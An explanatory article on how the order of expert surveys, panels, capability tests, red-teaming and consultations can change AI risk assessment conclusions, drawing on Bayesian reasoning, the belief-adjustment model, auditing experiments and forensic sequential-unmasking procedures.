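# Order effects when combining expert surveys, deliberation and red-teaming in AI risk assessment

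## What are the stages of an AI risk assessment, and what counts as an order effect?

An AI risk assessment is an attempt to work out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk is low enough to go ahead with the system. The harms that worry assessors most, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, have few or no past cases to count, so no single method is conclusive and assessors combine several. They survey experts, convene panels, test the model, attack it, and sometimes ask the public. Two teams that run the same steps on the same model might reach different conclusions if one questions its experts before the tests and the other after.

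### The stages

An expert survey is the simplest stage to run. Researchers send a questionnaire to people who work on the subject, and each person answers alone, once, from what they already know. The researchers usually reduce the resulting spread of opinions to an average or a median.

A Delphi survey repeats the questions over several rounds. After each round, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and each expert may then revise. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models for this kind of estimation, credits the basic design to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963. In a recent example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts split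 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They saw histograms of everyone's ratings before the second and third rounds, and 214 of them stayed to the end. The survey produced a probability of catastrophe for each risk and a ranking of the risks by severity.

In a panel discussion, experts talk to each other directly and know who is speaking. The organisers provide a question and perhaps some background papers. They get arguments, disagreements and sometimes a joint statement, but often no numerical estimate. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to produce an organised list of open questions. They also observed that the field has no consensus on the best methods for AI risk modelling.

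The next stages need access to the model. For a capability evaluation, testers at the developer or an outside organisation give the model a set of tasks, such as a benchmark of hacking exercises, and record a score. There is little room for opinion in the scoring once the tasks and the scoring rule exist, but there is plenty when people estimate the risk from the score. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a capability is only the source of a risk, and the harm also depends on who uses it, against what target and by what route.

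Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm, as an adversary would. The testers are typically security specialists or experts in a dangerous field such as virology. They start with access to the model and often a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with or through the AI model, and by what steps. They finish with a record of the attacks that worked. Red-teamers can pursue whatever looks promising, whereas a benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so what they are told at the start can greatly affect what they test.

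An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people with a task. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of volunteers access to the model, set everyone the same task, and compare the two groups' success. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Among participants with AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. Yet models of that generation were already beating experts on written biology benchmarks. An assessor in 2025 could therefore have had an alarming benchmark result and a fairly reassuring trial result about the same danger.

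In a public consultation, organisers give information to people with no special expertise, including those the technology might harm, and ask them which harms they fear and how much risk they would accept. Consultations can range from an opinion survey to a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads a briefing, meets for discussion and answers the survey again. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, includes such consultations among its methods.

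### The decision at the end

The assessment informs a decision about whether to go on developing a model, whether to release it, and with what protections. Most leading companies make that decision under a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protections, such as giving someone with a basic science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. Nine also contain conditions for holding back a release.

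The EU Code has a similar purpose. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that providers must define their acceptable level of risk in advance, so that they cannot raise it as a release date approaches.

### What counts as an order effect

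An order effect is a difference in the final judgement caused only by the order of the steps or pieces of evidence. Let J(A, B) be the average judgement of groups that go through A and then B. There is an order effect if J(A, B) differs from J(B, A).

An order effect is a difference in results caused only by the order in which experts see the material. An expert who puts a risk at 5% before seeing a test result and 10% afterwards has changed her mind in response to evidence. To find an order effect, assessors would have to compare her with similar experts who saw the same material in reverse order. The difference between the two orders would also have to be larger than the ordinary difference between panels that work in the same order, since those panels usually differ somewhat by chance.

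A hypothetical example helps separate three things that can happen when the order changes. A developer has finished a coding model and wants to know how likely criminals with little skill are to use it to shut down a hospital's computers within a year of its release. A panel of hospital security staff and a red team will each write a report, and a committee will read both and settle on a probability.

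Suppose first that both reports are finished before the committee reads either one. The panel's report is reassuring because it finds that hospitals keep offline backups and amateurs give up quickly. The red team's report is alarming because the model wrote working ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) in 3 of 20 attempts. A committee that reads the panel's report first settles on 6%, while an equally competent committee that reads the red team's report first settles on 3%. If that gap persists over many committees, they are weighting the same evidence differently depending on its position. Probability theory doesn't justify this difference. If the red team's report should triple the odds and the panel's report should halve them, the odds should end up at one and a half times their starting value in either order.

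Now suppose the stages have not yet happened. The panel meets first and agrees that an attacker would probably get in through a fraudulent email to staff. The red team takes this as its brief, spends three weeks on emails and finds little, and the committee settles on 3%. If the red team goes first instead, it has no brief and discovers that the model is good at finding flaws in infusion pump software. The panel then spends its afternoon on infusion pumps, and the committee settles on 12%. This is called path dependence. The results of an earlier stage determine what people examine in a later one, so a different order produces different evidence. It still counts as an order effect because the steps were the same. But both committees may have weighed their evidence well, and rereading the reports in another order would not help, because the first committee has no report about pumps.

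Path dependence can be useful. Murray and colleagues recommend using a model of the risk to decide which tests to run, since it can show where the uncertainty is greatest. CSET describes the EU process similarly, with findings from risk modelling that should inform the design of the tests. Without guidance, a red team might have spent its three weeks on something no criminal would attempt. Guidance saves effort on the routes the experts know about, but it can take attention away from routes they don't know about.

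In the last variant, the model changes between stages. The red team goes first and reports the ransomware. The developer then builds a filter that blocks such requests, the panel examines the filtered model, and the committee settles on 1%. If the panel had gone first, it would have examined the model without the filter. The two conclusions may well differ, but they are about different models, so the difference is not an order effect under the definition above.

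In real assessments, the model often changes between stages. A developer that follows the EU Code and finds a risk unacceptable has to add protections and then assess the model again. The model may also change within a stage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists mid-study model updates among the threats to a study's validity and recommends fixing the version. The version also limits what a result applies to. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers models without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, so their figures do not describe a product with those classifiers switched on. A fair comparison of two orders requires keeping the model fixed, or at least recording which version people examined at each stage.

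### What can shift

The probability is the most visible output. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% on average if current practices continue (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). An order effect of two or three points would fall within that interval, but it could still change the ranking of risks. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, so a very small shift would decide which came first. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the descriptions on their severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line they use for comparison. Although this caution isn't about order, an order effect of the same size would have the same result.

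The list of risks under consideration can also change. This is easier to miss, because a danger that nobody wrote down gets no probability or rank, and a reader of the final report has no way to notice that it is missing. In the hospital example, the committee that never heard about infusion pumps would have published an estimate for the wrong attack.

An order effect can also appear in experts' stated confidence. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range. Two orders could produce the same central figure of 5%, but one with a range of 4% to 6% and the other with a range of 1% to 20%. A cautious developer would treat those two findings quite differently.

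A shift in the risk estimate changes the release decision only if it crosses the developer's limit. If the hospital developer had set its limit at 5%, the committee that estimated 6% would hold the model back and the one that estimated 3% would release it. With a limit of 20%, both would release it, so the order of reading would make no practical difference. But thresholds in current frameworks mostly describe what a model can do rather than how probable a harm is, so a shift of a few points in an expert panel's estimate may not change the decision. Order can matter more when people judge whether ambiguous test results mean that a model has crossed a threshold, and when they choose which tests to run.

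### What evidence exists

No published study appears to have run the same AI risk assessment in two orders and compared the conclusions, probably in part because of the time required. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used two rounds of estimates from nine cybersecurity experts, and a single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason. Such an exercise takes weeks or months, and testing for order effects would require at least two, each with different experts. More broadly, evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world remains limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

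The case therefore has to rest on evidence from neighbouring fields. Auditing is a close parallel because auditors also revise their view of a company with each piece of evidence they gather, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) describes. Accounting researchers have studied order effects for decades, mostly using Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, a formula for how people revise a belief one piece of evidence at a time. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews that work. Other evidence comes from experiments with forensic examiners, studies of question order and feedback in Delphi surveys, and research on deliberative polls. A few AI studies, which are closer to the subject, questioned experts before and after a test.

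These sources differ in how relevant they are to the hospital example. Experiments that give auditors the same documents in different orders can show that position changes the weight of evidence, but they cannot show path dependence because the evidence is fixed in advance. The AI studies involve the right experts and the right kind of result. But unless some of the experts saw the material in the opposite order, a change between the two answers shows only that the experts learned something, not whether the order mattered.

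## Why would the same evidence lead to different conclusions in a different order?

Calling an order effect a mistake requires a standard for the right answer. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is how probability theory revises a belief when evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to follow with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance that a hypothesis is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

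### Where order cannot matter

A committee starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, that a new AI model would substantially help criminals. A red team then reports a successful attack, which is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. Next the committee reads a reassuring expert survey, whose result is half as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't, and the odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%. A second committee starts with the same odds but reads the survey first, so it drops to 1 to 8, or 11%, and then rises to 1 to 2 after the red-team report. The committees are 39 percentage points apart after the first piece of evidence, but both end at 33% because multiplying the odds by 4 and by 1/2 gives the same result in either order.

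The same holds when the pieces of evidence overlap, though the arithmetic needs more care. Say the red team's attack would occur with probability 80% if the model is dangerous and 20% if it isn't, a ratio of 4. A high benchmark score has probabilities of 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3. Both depend on the same coding skill, so they tend to occur together: the probability of seeing both is 54% if the model is dangerous and 9% if it isn't. The pair therefore has a ratio of 6, rather than 12. A committee that hears about the attack first should multiply by 4 and then by only 1.5 for the benchmark, since the attack already made a high score likely. A committee that starts with the benchmark should multiply by 3 and then by 2. Both go from 20% to 60%. (Two committees that ignored the overlap would also agree with each other, at 75%, and both would be wrong.)

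Asking people for an opinion can change that opinion, contrary to what this reasoning assumes. In a well-known American poll, 53% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 59% did when asked about Al Gore first. For Gore, the figure was 75% when he came first and 65% when he came after Clinton. Some psychologists model such results with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of two measurements can change their outcomes. Moreira and de Barros (2021), in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, argue that ordinary probability is enough to explain them. In their model, a respondent who reflects on a question and leans towards yes takes that leaning as evidence. If she thinks the two questions are related, her view on the second one changes too.

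The formula can shift estimates considerably. Suppose an expert thinks it 70% likely that a model can help with malware, 50% likely that it can help with bioweapons, and 45% likely that it can do both. After she answers the malware question, the formula raises her bioweapons estimate to 57%. It also raises her malware estimate to 84%, even though nobody has given her new information. That second increase is reasonable if the question reminded her of a relevant incident, but otherwise she is treating her own opinion as evidence that it is correct.

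### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn published their belief-adjustment model in 1992. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, restate its main equation:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

- Sₖ is the person's belief after k pieces of evidence, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and Sₖ₋₁ is the belief just before the latest piece.
- xₖ is the latest piece of evidence, and s(xₖ) is how strong it seems to that person.
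- R is the reference point against which the person compares the evidence.
- wₖ is the weight the person gives to the evidence, from 0 to 1.

The weight wₖ depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. It is αSₖ₋₁ for evidence at or below the reference point and β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for evidence above it. The constants α and β, also between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivities to negative and positive evidence. Negative evidence therefore has the greatest effect on someone who was confident, and positive evidence on someone who was pessimistic, a pattern psychologists call a contrast effect.

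When people judge whether evidence counts for or against a claim, Hogarth and Einhorn set R to 0 and let the evidence run from −1 to +1. Suppose a committee is judging the claim that a model is safe to release. Its belief starts at 0.5, both sensitivities are 1, and it reads one reassuring report of strength +0.6 and one alarming report of strength −0.6. If the reassuring report comes first, its weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and belief rises by 0.3 to 0.8. The alarming report then has a weight of 0.8, so belief falls by 0.48 to 0.32. In the reverse order, belief first drops to 0.2, the reassuring report then has a weight of 0.8, and belief ends at 0.68. Two equally strong opposing reports should cancel out, but the committee leans towards whichever it read last.

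In this version, the gap for any two conflicting reports equals αβ times the product of their strengths, regardless of the starting belief. Here that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two reports of strength 0.2 would leave a gap of only 0.04. If both reports point the same way, there is no gap, which matches the prediction that *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* attributes to Hogarth and Einhorn.

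Assessment stages often produce probabilities rather than arguments for or against. For these estimates, Hogarth and Einhorn set the reference point R to the current belief, so in their model people move part of the way towards each new figure. A committee that starts at 50% and reads two reports, with estimates of 80% and 20%, would end at 36% if it read the 20% estimate last and at 64% if it read the 80% estimate last.

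So far the committee has revised its belief after every report, which Hogarth and Einhorn call step-by-step judgement. In end-of-sequence judgement, people take in all the evidence and then adjust their belief once. One version of the end-of-sequence equation starts from the first piece of evidence instead of a prior belief, so it treats that piece differently from the rest. Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, summarise the resulting predictions for people who are not short of time as follows.

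| Conflicting evidence | Estimate after each item | One estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Few, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Few, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Many items | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

Complex evidence produces recency in both columns because people who cannot hold it all in mind revise their views as they go. With a long series, people tire and each new item is a smaller share of the evidence they have seen, so later items change their views less. An AI risk assessment usually ends with a handful of complicated reports, so the middle row seems the closest match. The bottom row is less certain, because Pietsch and Messier cite several experiments in which amateur investors read a long series of items and still showed recency, perhaps because the items were too simple to tire anyone.

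Even when the order of the evidence is fixed, asking a committee for an interim number after each report may change its final one. In four experiments on organisational opinion surveys, with 868 participants, White and colleagues found that rating one item made people's rating of a contrasting second item more extreme.

### How well the predictions hold up

An early test supported the formula. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence conflicted, and a larger effect when the conflicting items differed more in strength, as the formula implies. Recency remained even after participants received training for the task.

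Recency can also have a simpler cause, which is that people give too little weight to what they believed before. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes an experiment in which people drew eight coloured beads and guessed which box they came from. When two sequences were mirror images, people leaned towards the colour that was more common at the end of each. If people discount their existing belief a little at every update, they discount the oldest evidence the most times. Suppose the committee that began at 20% raises its odds to the power 0.8 before each update, which pulls them towards even odds. It would end at 38% with the survey last and at 49% with the red team last, whereas Bayes' rule gives 33% in either order.

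Averages like these can hide large differences between people. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, asked online participants whether they were drawing from a mostly blue or a mostly orange deck. They saw four cards one at a time and gave a probability after each. In the version with weak evidence, where 60% of a deck's cards had its main colour, two blue cards and one orange card should lead to 60% for the blue deck in any order. The average estimate was 9 points lower when the orange card came last than when it came earlier. Only a quarter to a third of participants showed this order effect, and most of the others showed almost none. Among those who showed it, estimates were 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting card came last, depending on the version and the sequence, and were often low enough to favour the wrong deck.

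A small committee might therefore have a serious order effect or none, depending on who is in it. Encouragingly, the overreaction mostly disappeared once another card arrived. Sarnoff also found that people became more extreme, by up to about 15 points, when they built up a belief card by card than when they were given the same belief as a starting probability and updated from there. By analogy, an assessor who sat through every stage could end up more certain than a colleague who joined late and was told only the current estimate.

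Participants in card experiments know exactly how informative each card is, whereas no one knows the true likelihood ratio of a jailbreak. That ambiguity may make the order of evidence matter more, but it may also make experts reluctant to change their estimates at all. Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, proposed that confidence determines the direction of the order effect, with confident people sticking to early beliefs and unsure people overreacting to late evidence. This held for students but not for experienced auditors.

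### Anchoring

Anchoring is the effect of a first number on later estimates, even when that number isn't evidence of anything. In the classic demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. The Many Labs project, which repeated a set of psychology experiments in 36 samples in 2014, found strong anchoring with similar questions.

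Psychologists agree less about the cause. One explanation is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early. If so, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four studies with 898 participants, and found no such effect. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies that departed from the classic design, so an assessment that opens with a number may not suffer from it.

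Anchoring, where it occurs, works against recency. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* describes anchoring as overweighting initial estimates and underweighting new evidence, whereas recency means overweighting the newest evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn use "anchor" differently, to mean the current belief. Their anchor moves with every report, so a process of anchoring and adjustment can produce recency.

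A committee could show both anchoring and recency effects. If it sees another group's forecast of 20% before reading two reports, it might stay too close to 20% and also lean towards the second report. Comparing committees that read the reports in opposite orders would reveal the recency effect but not the anchoring, since they would all have seen the same forecast. To detect anchoring, an experimenter would have to change the forecast and keep the reports and their order the same.

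### Bias that passes between stages

The committees described so far have read finished reports. In practice, the people who write one report have often heard about another, which can distort the evidence before a committee sees it. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (Dror, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways this happens in forensic science.

In a bias cascade, irrelevant information from one stage influences the next. In some places, the person who collects evidence at a crime scene also analyses it in the laboratory, so what they heard at the scene can influence their analysis. The equivalent in AI would be a tester who marks a half-working program as a success because they know a panel was alarmed about ransomware. Whether information is irrelevant depends on the task. The panel's worry is useful to a tester deciding what to try, but irrelevant to judging whether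 the program works.

In a bias snowball, the distortion grows because lines of evidence that should be independent influence one another. Dror and colleagues give the example of an examiner who compares a bite mark with a suspect's teeth after learning that DNA from the bite matched the suspect. If the DNA result sways the examiner, the court hears it twice, once directly and once through the examiner's opinion of the bite mark.

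Suppose the committee begins at 20%, and the red-team finding, with its likelihood ratio of 4, raises its estimate to 50%. An expert panel then reports concern, and the committee gives that report a ratio of 2, raising the estimate to 67%. But if the panel was concerned only because it had heard about the red team's finding, the committee has counted that finding twice and should have stayed at 50%. Had the panel reported before the red team started, its opinion would have been independent of the finding. As remedies, Dror and colleagues suggest using different people at different stages and passing on only what the next stage needs.

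### Why a perfect Bayesian is still affected

A committee that made none of these errors could still reach different conclusions in different orders. Suppose it follows Bayes' rule exactly, starts with an estimate of 20%, and stops work on any risk that falls below 15%. If the survey comes first, the estimate drops to 11% and the committee stops before the red team starts. If the red team goes first, the estimate rises to 50%, and the survey then lowers it to 33%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order when the committee sees the same evidence, but in the first case it never sees the red team's results.

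Some papers, such as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), call the Bayesian guarantee "path independence", which makes it sound broader than it is. The guarantee covers only the order in which people take in a fixed set of evidence, so it doesn't cover path dependence.

Path dependence is distinct from bias, however. Suppose attackers could get into a hospital through staff email with probability 30% and through its infusion pumps with probability 10%, independently of each other. The chance that at least one route is open is 37%. The assessors can run only one conclusive test. If they test email, their estimate will rise to 100% if that route is open and fall to 10% if it is closed. If they test the pumps, it will rise to 100% or fall to 30%. Weighted by probability, the results average 37% under either plan, so neither choice biases the estimate. But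 if only the pumps are vulnerable, testing email leads to an estimate of 10% and testing the pumps leads to 100%, even though nobody has made an error in reasoning. The early stage that chose the test has therefore largely determined the conclusion.

Human error makes this worse when it affects the decision to stop. Gagnon Bartsch and Bushong (2022) model a learner who overrates results that exceed expectations and underrates results that fall short. The learner's beliefs swing too much and lean towards recent results, and these swings can make the learner stop learning too soon. In Sarnoff's experiment, the next card usually corrected an overreaction, but participants could not refuse it. A committee that overreacts to one reassuring report can cancel the test that would have corrected the error.

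### When order dependence is reasonable

If a cheap benchmark shows that a model can't write a working program, the money for ransomware tests could go towards a danger that hasn't been ruled out. The resulting assessment should be better on average than one that spread the same budget evenly, even though it depends on which evidence came first. But if the rules let assessors stop too easily, they will end the search after an early reassuring result and continue it after an early alarming one.

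Giving more weight to the later result can also be sensible when a developer has retrained the model between two tests, because that result is better evidence about the version now available.

The order can itself be evidence. A developer that chooses the order of the stages might begin with the one most likely to produce a low risk estimate and stop there. An outside reader who knows this should take the missing tests into account and trust the estimate less than the same figure from an assessor who did not choose the order.

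None of these reasons applies to two finished reports about an unchanged model, read in an order that nobody chose for a purpose.

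## What happens when auditors and forensic examiners receive evidence in a different order?

Auditing researchers have studied this question in many experiments. An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are reliable, and sometimes must judge whether the company is a going concern, meaning it will stay in business for the next twelve months. The evidence is often mixed. For example, a company might have lost its biggest customer but secured a new loan. In the standard experiment, researchers randomly divide auditors into two groups that read the same good and bad news in opposite orders.

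### How much the order matters to auditors

Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, ran two such experiments with auditors from a Big Four firm in Germany. They based the case on a real audit of a company in financial difficulty. In the first experiment, 161 auditors with an average of 11 years' experience read the background and the accounts, then estimated the probability that the company would survive the year. They then read two positive and two negative items, giving a new estimate after each one. Estimates rose from 55.0% to 63.4% in the group that read the positive items last, and fell from 52.7% to 48.7% in the group that read the negative items last. The two changes differed by 12.4 percentage points, although both groups read the same four items.

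In the second experiment, 92 auditors read eight longer items and gave a single new estimate at the end. Their estimates rose by 0.8 points when the good news came last and fell by 10.9 points when the bad news came last, a gap of 11.7 points. This fits the belief-adjustment model's prediction for complex evidence.

AI risk assessors usually deal with much smaller probabilities, so they can't just add or subtract 12 points. In the first experiment, one order produced odds about 1.7 times as high as the other, after adjusting for the groups' slightly different starting points. If the same ratio held for small probabilities, which the experiment did not test, a committee that would settle on 5% in one order would settle on about 8% in the other.

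Disagreement between individuals was larger than the order effect. Among auditors who read the same items in the same order, final estimates had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that much variation, the averages of two nine-person panels would differ by more than 9 points about a third of the time, even if both panels read the evidence in the same order. Anyone who compared just one panel in each order would struggle to tell a 12-point order effect from chance.

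*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* reports four other experiments that found the same tendency, using detailed cases and 251 experienced auditors. When the evidence was all positive or all negative, its order made no significant difference. When the evidence was mixed, later items had more influence, except among auditors who read just two items and gave one estimate at the end. By analogy, if an AI committee's survey and red-team reports agree, the order in which it reads them should matter little.

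In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996) asked 57 auditors how strongly they believed that a company's internal controls, the routines meant to catch mistakes and fraud, could prevent serious errors in its accounts. Some read two positive items of evidence and then two negative ones, and others read the negative ones first. All of them revised their belief after each item, and they too gave more weight to what came last.

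*"Order Effects" Revisited* describes auditors who gave more weight to the last items they read, even though the evidence was undated and they had no reason to think those items were the most recent. Favouring later evidence may be defensible when it is newer, as it often is. For example, a loan agreed last week may be a better guide to a company's prospects than a bad quarter last year.

### When the effect shrinks or reverses

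Recency is common in these studies but not universal. Pietsch and Messier describe a 1993 experiment by Kennedy in which auditors read eight items, gave one estimate at the end and showed no recency, although business students did on the same task. Koch and colleagues also used eight items in their second experiment but got different results. They think this is because their task was harder. Their items averaged 73 words, which is still shorter than reports on dangerous AI capabilities, and came with an extensive background story, whereas Kennedy's averaged 13 words and had no background story.

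The order effect can also run the other way. Vinson, Pike and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Audit Evidence Framing on Auditors' Judgment*, simulated an auditor's interview with a client about an account that might contain a misstatement. Auditors who heard a positively worded answer at the start were less likely to change their initial assessment than those who heard the positive and negative wordings together. The early favourable description apparently made them slower to respond to what followed. An AI assessment that opens with a briefing from the developer could have the same problem, though the experiment concerned the wording of evidence as well as its timing.

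The evidence conflicts on whether experience reduces recency effects. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found less recency among more experienced auditors, but Jensen and colleagues did not. In the first German experiment, years of general experience made no significant difference, but auditors who knew the case company's industry, steel, showed a smaller effect. According to Pietsch and Messier, *Belief Revision in Accounting* concludes from a broader set of studies that experience and knowledge generally fail to reduce recency, and in a few cases increase it. That review also notes that most studies vary one factor at a time, so they can't show whether experience helps only in certain conditions.

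Lawyers and judges do not seem much better at resisting order effects. *Order effects and the evaluation bias in legal decision making* (2025) reports that summaries of real cases produced these effects in judges, prosecutors, attorneys and people with no legal training. All four groups also showed the pattern that White and colleagues found with organisational surveys, in which rating one item makes people judge an opposing item more extremely.

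Effort may matter more than experience. Kennedy argued that recency comes from taking mental shortcuts, and found that it shrank when people knew they would have to justify their judgement. *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment* (Cushing and Ahlawat, 1996) reported a similar result when auditors had to document their work. The German experiments provide weaker evidence for the same idea. In the long case, auditors who scored higher on a questionnaire about professional scepticism reported thinking harder, and harder thinking went with less recency. In the shorter case, the order gap was 16.5 points for the half who scored lower on questioning claims, seeking knowledge and postponing judgement, and 7.6 points for the half who scored higher. Statistical support for both findings was marginal, and effort was self-reported.

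Koch and colleagues also show how scepticism might help. Among the less sceptical half of auditors, the two good items raised the estimate by 21.6 points when they came first and by 30.3 when they followed the bad news. This difference is the contrast effect in the belief-adjustment model, and the more sceptical auditors showed less of it, particularly for bad news. Scepticism was unrelated to how relevant people thought each item was, so the more sceptical auditors were not more negative about the evidence in general.

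Another obvious safeguard is to have a second person review the judgement. AI risk committees often work from judgements their staff have already made, much as a senior auditor reviews a junior's file. Messier and Tubbs tested what happens when the junior's judgement contains a recency effect. They expected the reviewer's experience to matter, but found only weak support for this. A senior reviewer who reads the summary in the same order, ending with the same conclusion, may not notice anything wrong.

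Time pressure could weaken or strengthen recency effects. When Pietsch and Messier reviewed the literature in 2017, nobody had tested this in accounting, so they offer only predictions. A moderate deadline may make people concentrate and consider the evidence as a whole. A severe one may overload them, so that they go back to updating their judgment after each item or ignore part of the file. Pietsch and Messier also cite an experiment in which time pressure reduced the extent and depth of auditors' testing. An AI team in the last week before a release might therefore run fewer tests and give too much weight to whichever report arrived last.

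### Whether the decision changes

These experiments mostly measured beliefs. Koch and colleagues asked for a probability of survival, not the opinion the auditor would publish. The gap between estimates of 49% and 63% changes the published opinion only if the auditor's cut-off lies between them, as with the AI developer's risk limit.

An auditor also has to decide what to check next. Auditors who trust a company's controls do less substantive testing, the term in the title of Jensen and colleagues' paper for detailed checks of transactions and balances. If the order of four items changes how much auditors trust the controls, it may also change how much they check. That would be path dependence starting from a recency effect, and the final accounts might contain an error that the auditor would have found if the items had come in the other order. This is an inference, because the experimenters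 supplied all the evidence.

### Order as a remedy in forensic science

The order of evidence is a source of error in these auditing experiments, but forensic researchers also use it to reduce error by controlling what an examiner learns and when.

Forensic researchers often use the case of Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon, to explain why the order of evidence needs to be controlled. After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the scene was his, and they were wrong. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes how the error could have built up. A computer search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners then compared the prints side by side without first analysing each one alone, which made it easier to find in one what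 they had seen in the other. They also knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. The colleagues who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion, so their agreement wasn't independent.

Linear Sequential Unmasking is a procedure for preventing this. In its original form, the examiner analyses the sample from the crime scene before seeing anything from the suspect. Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version in 2021, called LSU-E, which they intended for any kind of forensic work. It also aims to make examiners more consistent, since bias isn't the only reason they disagree: in one study, fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusion 10% of the time. In practice, the expanded procedure works roughly like this:

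1. A case manager, who does not analyse the evidence, goes through the file and removes whatever is irrelevant to the examiner's task.
2. The case manager rates the remaining items for biasing power, objectivity and relevance, and uses the ratings to set an order.
3. The examiner analyses the evidence itself, such as the print from the scene, and records a conclusion.
4. The examiner then receives the other relevant items in the planned order.
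5. If an item changes the conclusion, the examiner records the change and gives a reason for it.

CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, defines biasing power as how strongly a piece of information could push an analyst towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how consistently different analysts would interpret the information. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. *Operation makalu air crash*, which is about identifying victims by their teeth, has an example of each. Asking the family whether the victim had a particular tooth removed is strongly biasing, a photograph of the teeth is more objective than a handwritten dental chart, and the materials of the victim's fillings are more relevant than a history of gum disease.

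Quigley-McBride and colleagues provide a worksheet for the ratings, with a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Their suggestions include these:

| What the examiner could learn | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A comparison with the suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| The ranking from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
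| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The rows at the extremes are easy to decide. The examiner starts with the crime-scene sample and never needs to hear about the confession. The middle rows are harder because the criteria conflict. The suspect's fingerprint can bias the examiner, but they need it to make a comparison, so they should see it only after describing the crime-scene print. For the database ranking, the worksheet's designers suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates, so that the examiner sees the ranking only after judging them all. *Biased and Biasing* applies the same principle to detectives, who should watch the camera footage before reading the eyewitness statements.

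The ratings are themselves judgements, and the worksheet has no formula for combining them. Laboratories could set a cut-off above which an examiner never sees an item, but the worksheet's designers doubt that one cut-off would suit every case and discipline. The procedure is also awkward to use when evidence doesn't arrive as separate items. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on investigators, finds it unclear how to apply the method at the scene. At a minimum, the written record lets an outsider see what the examiner knew at each point. CSAFE suggests that the record could help jurors decide how far to trust an expert.

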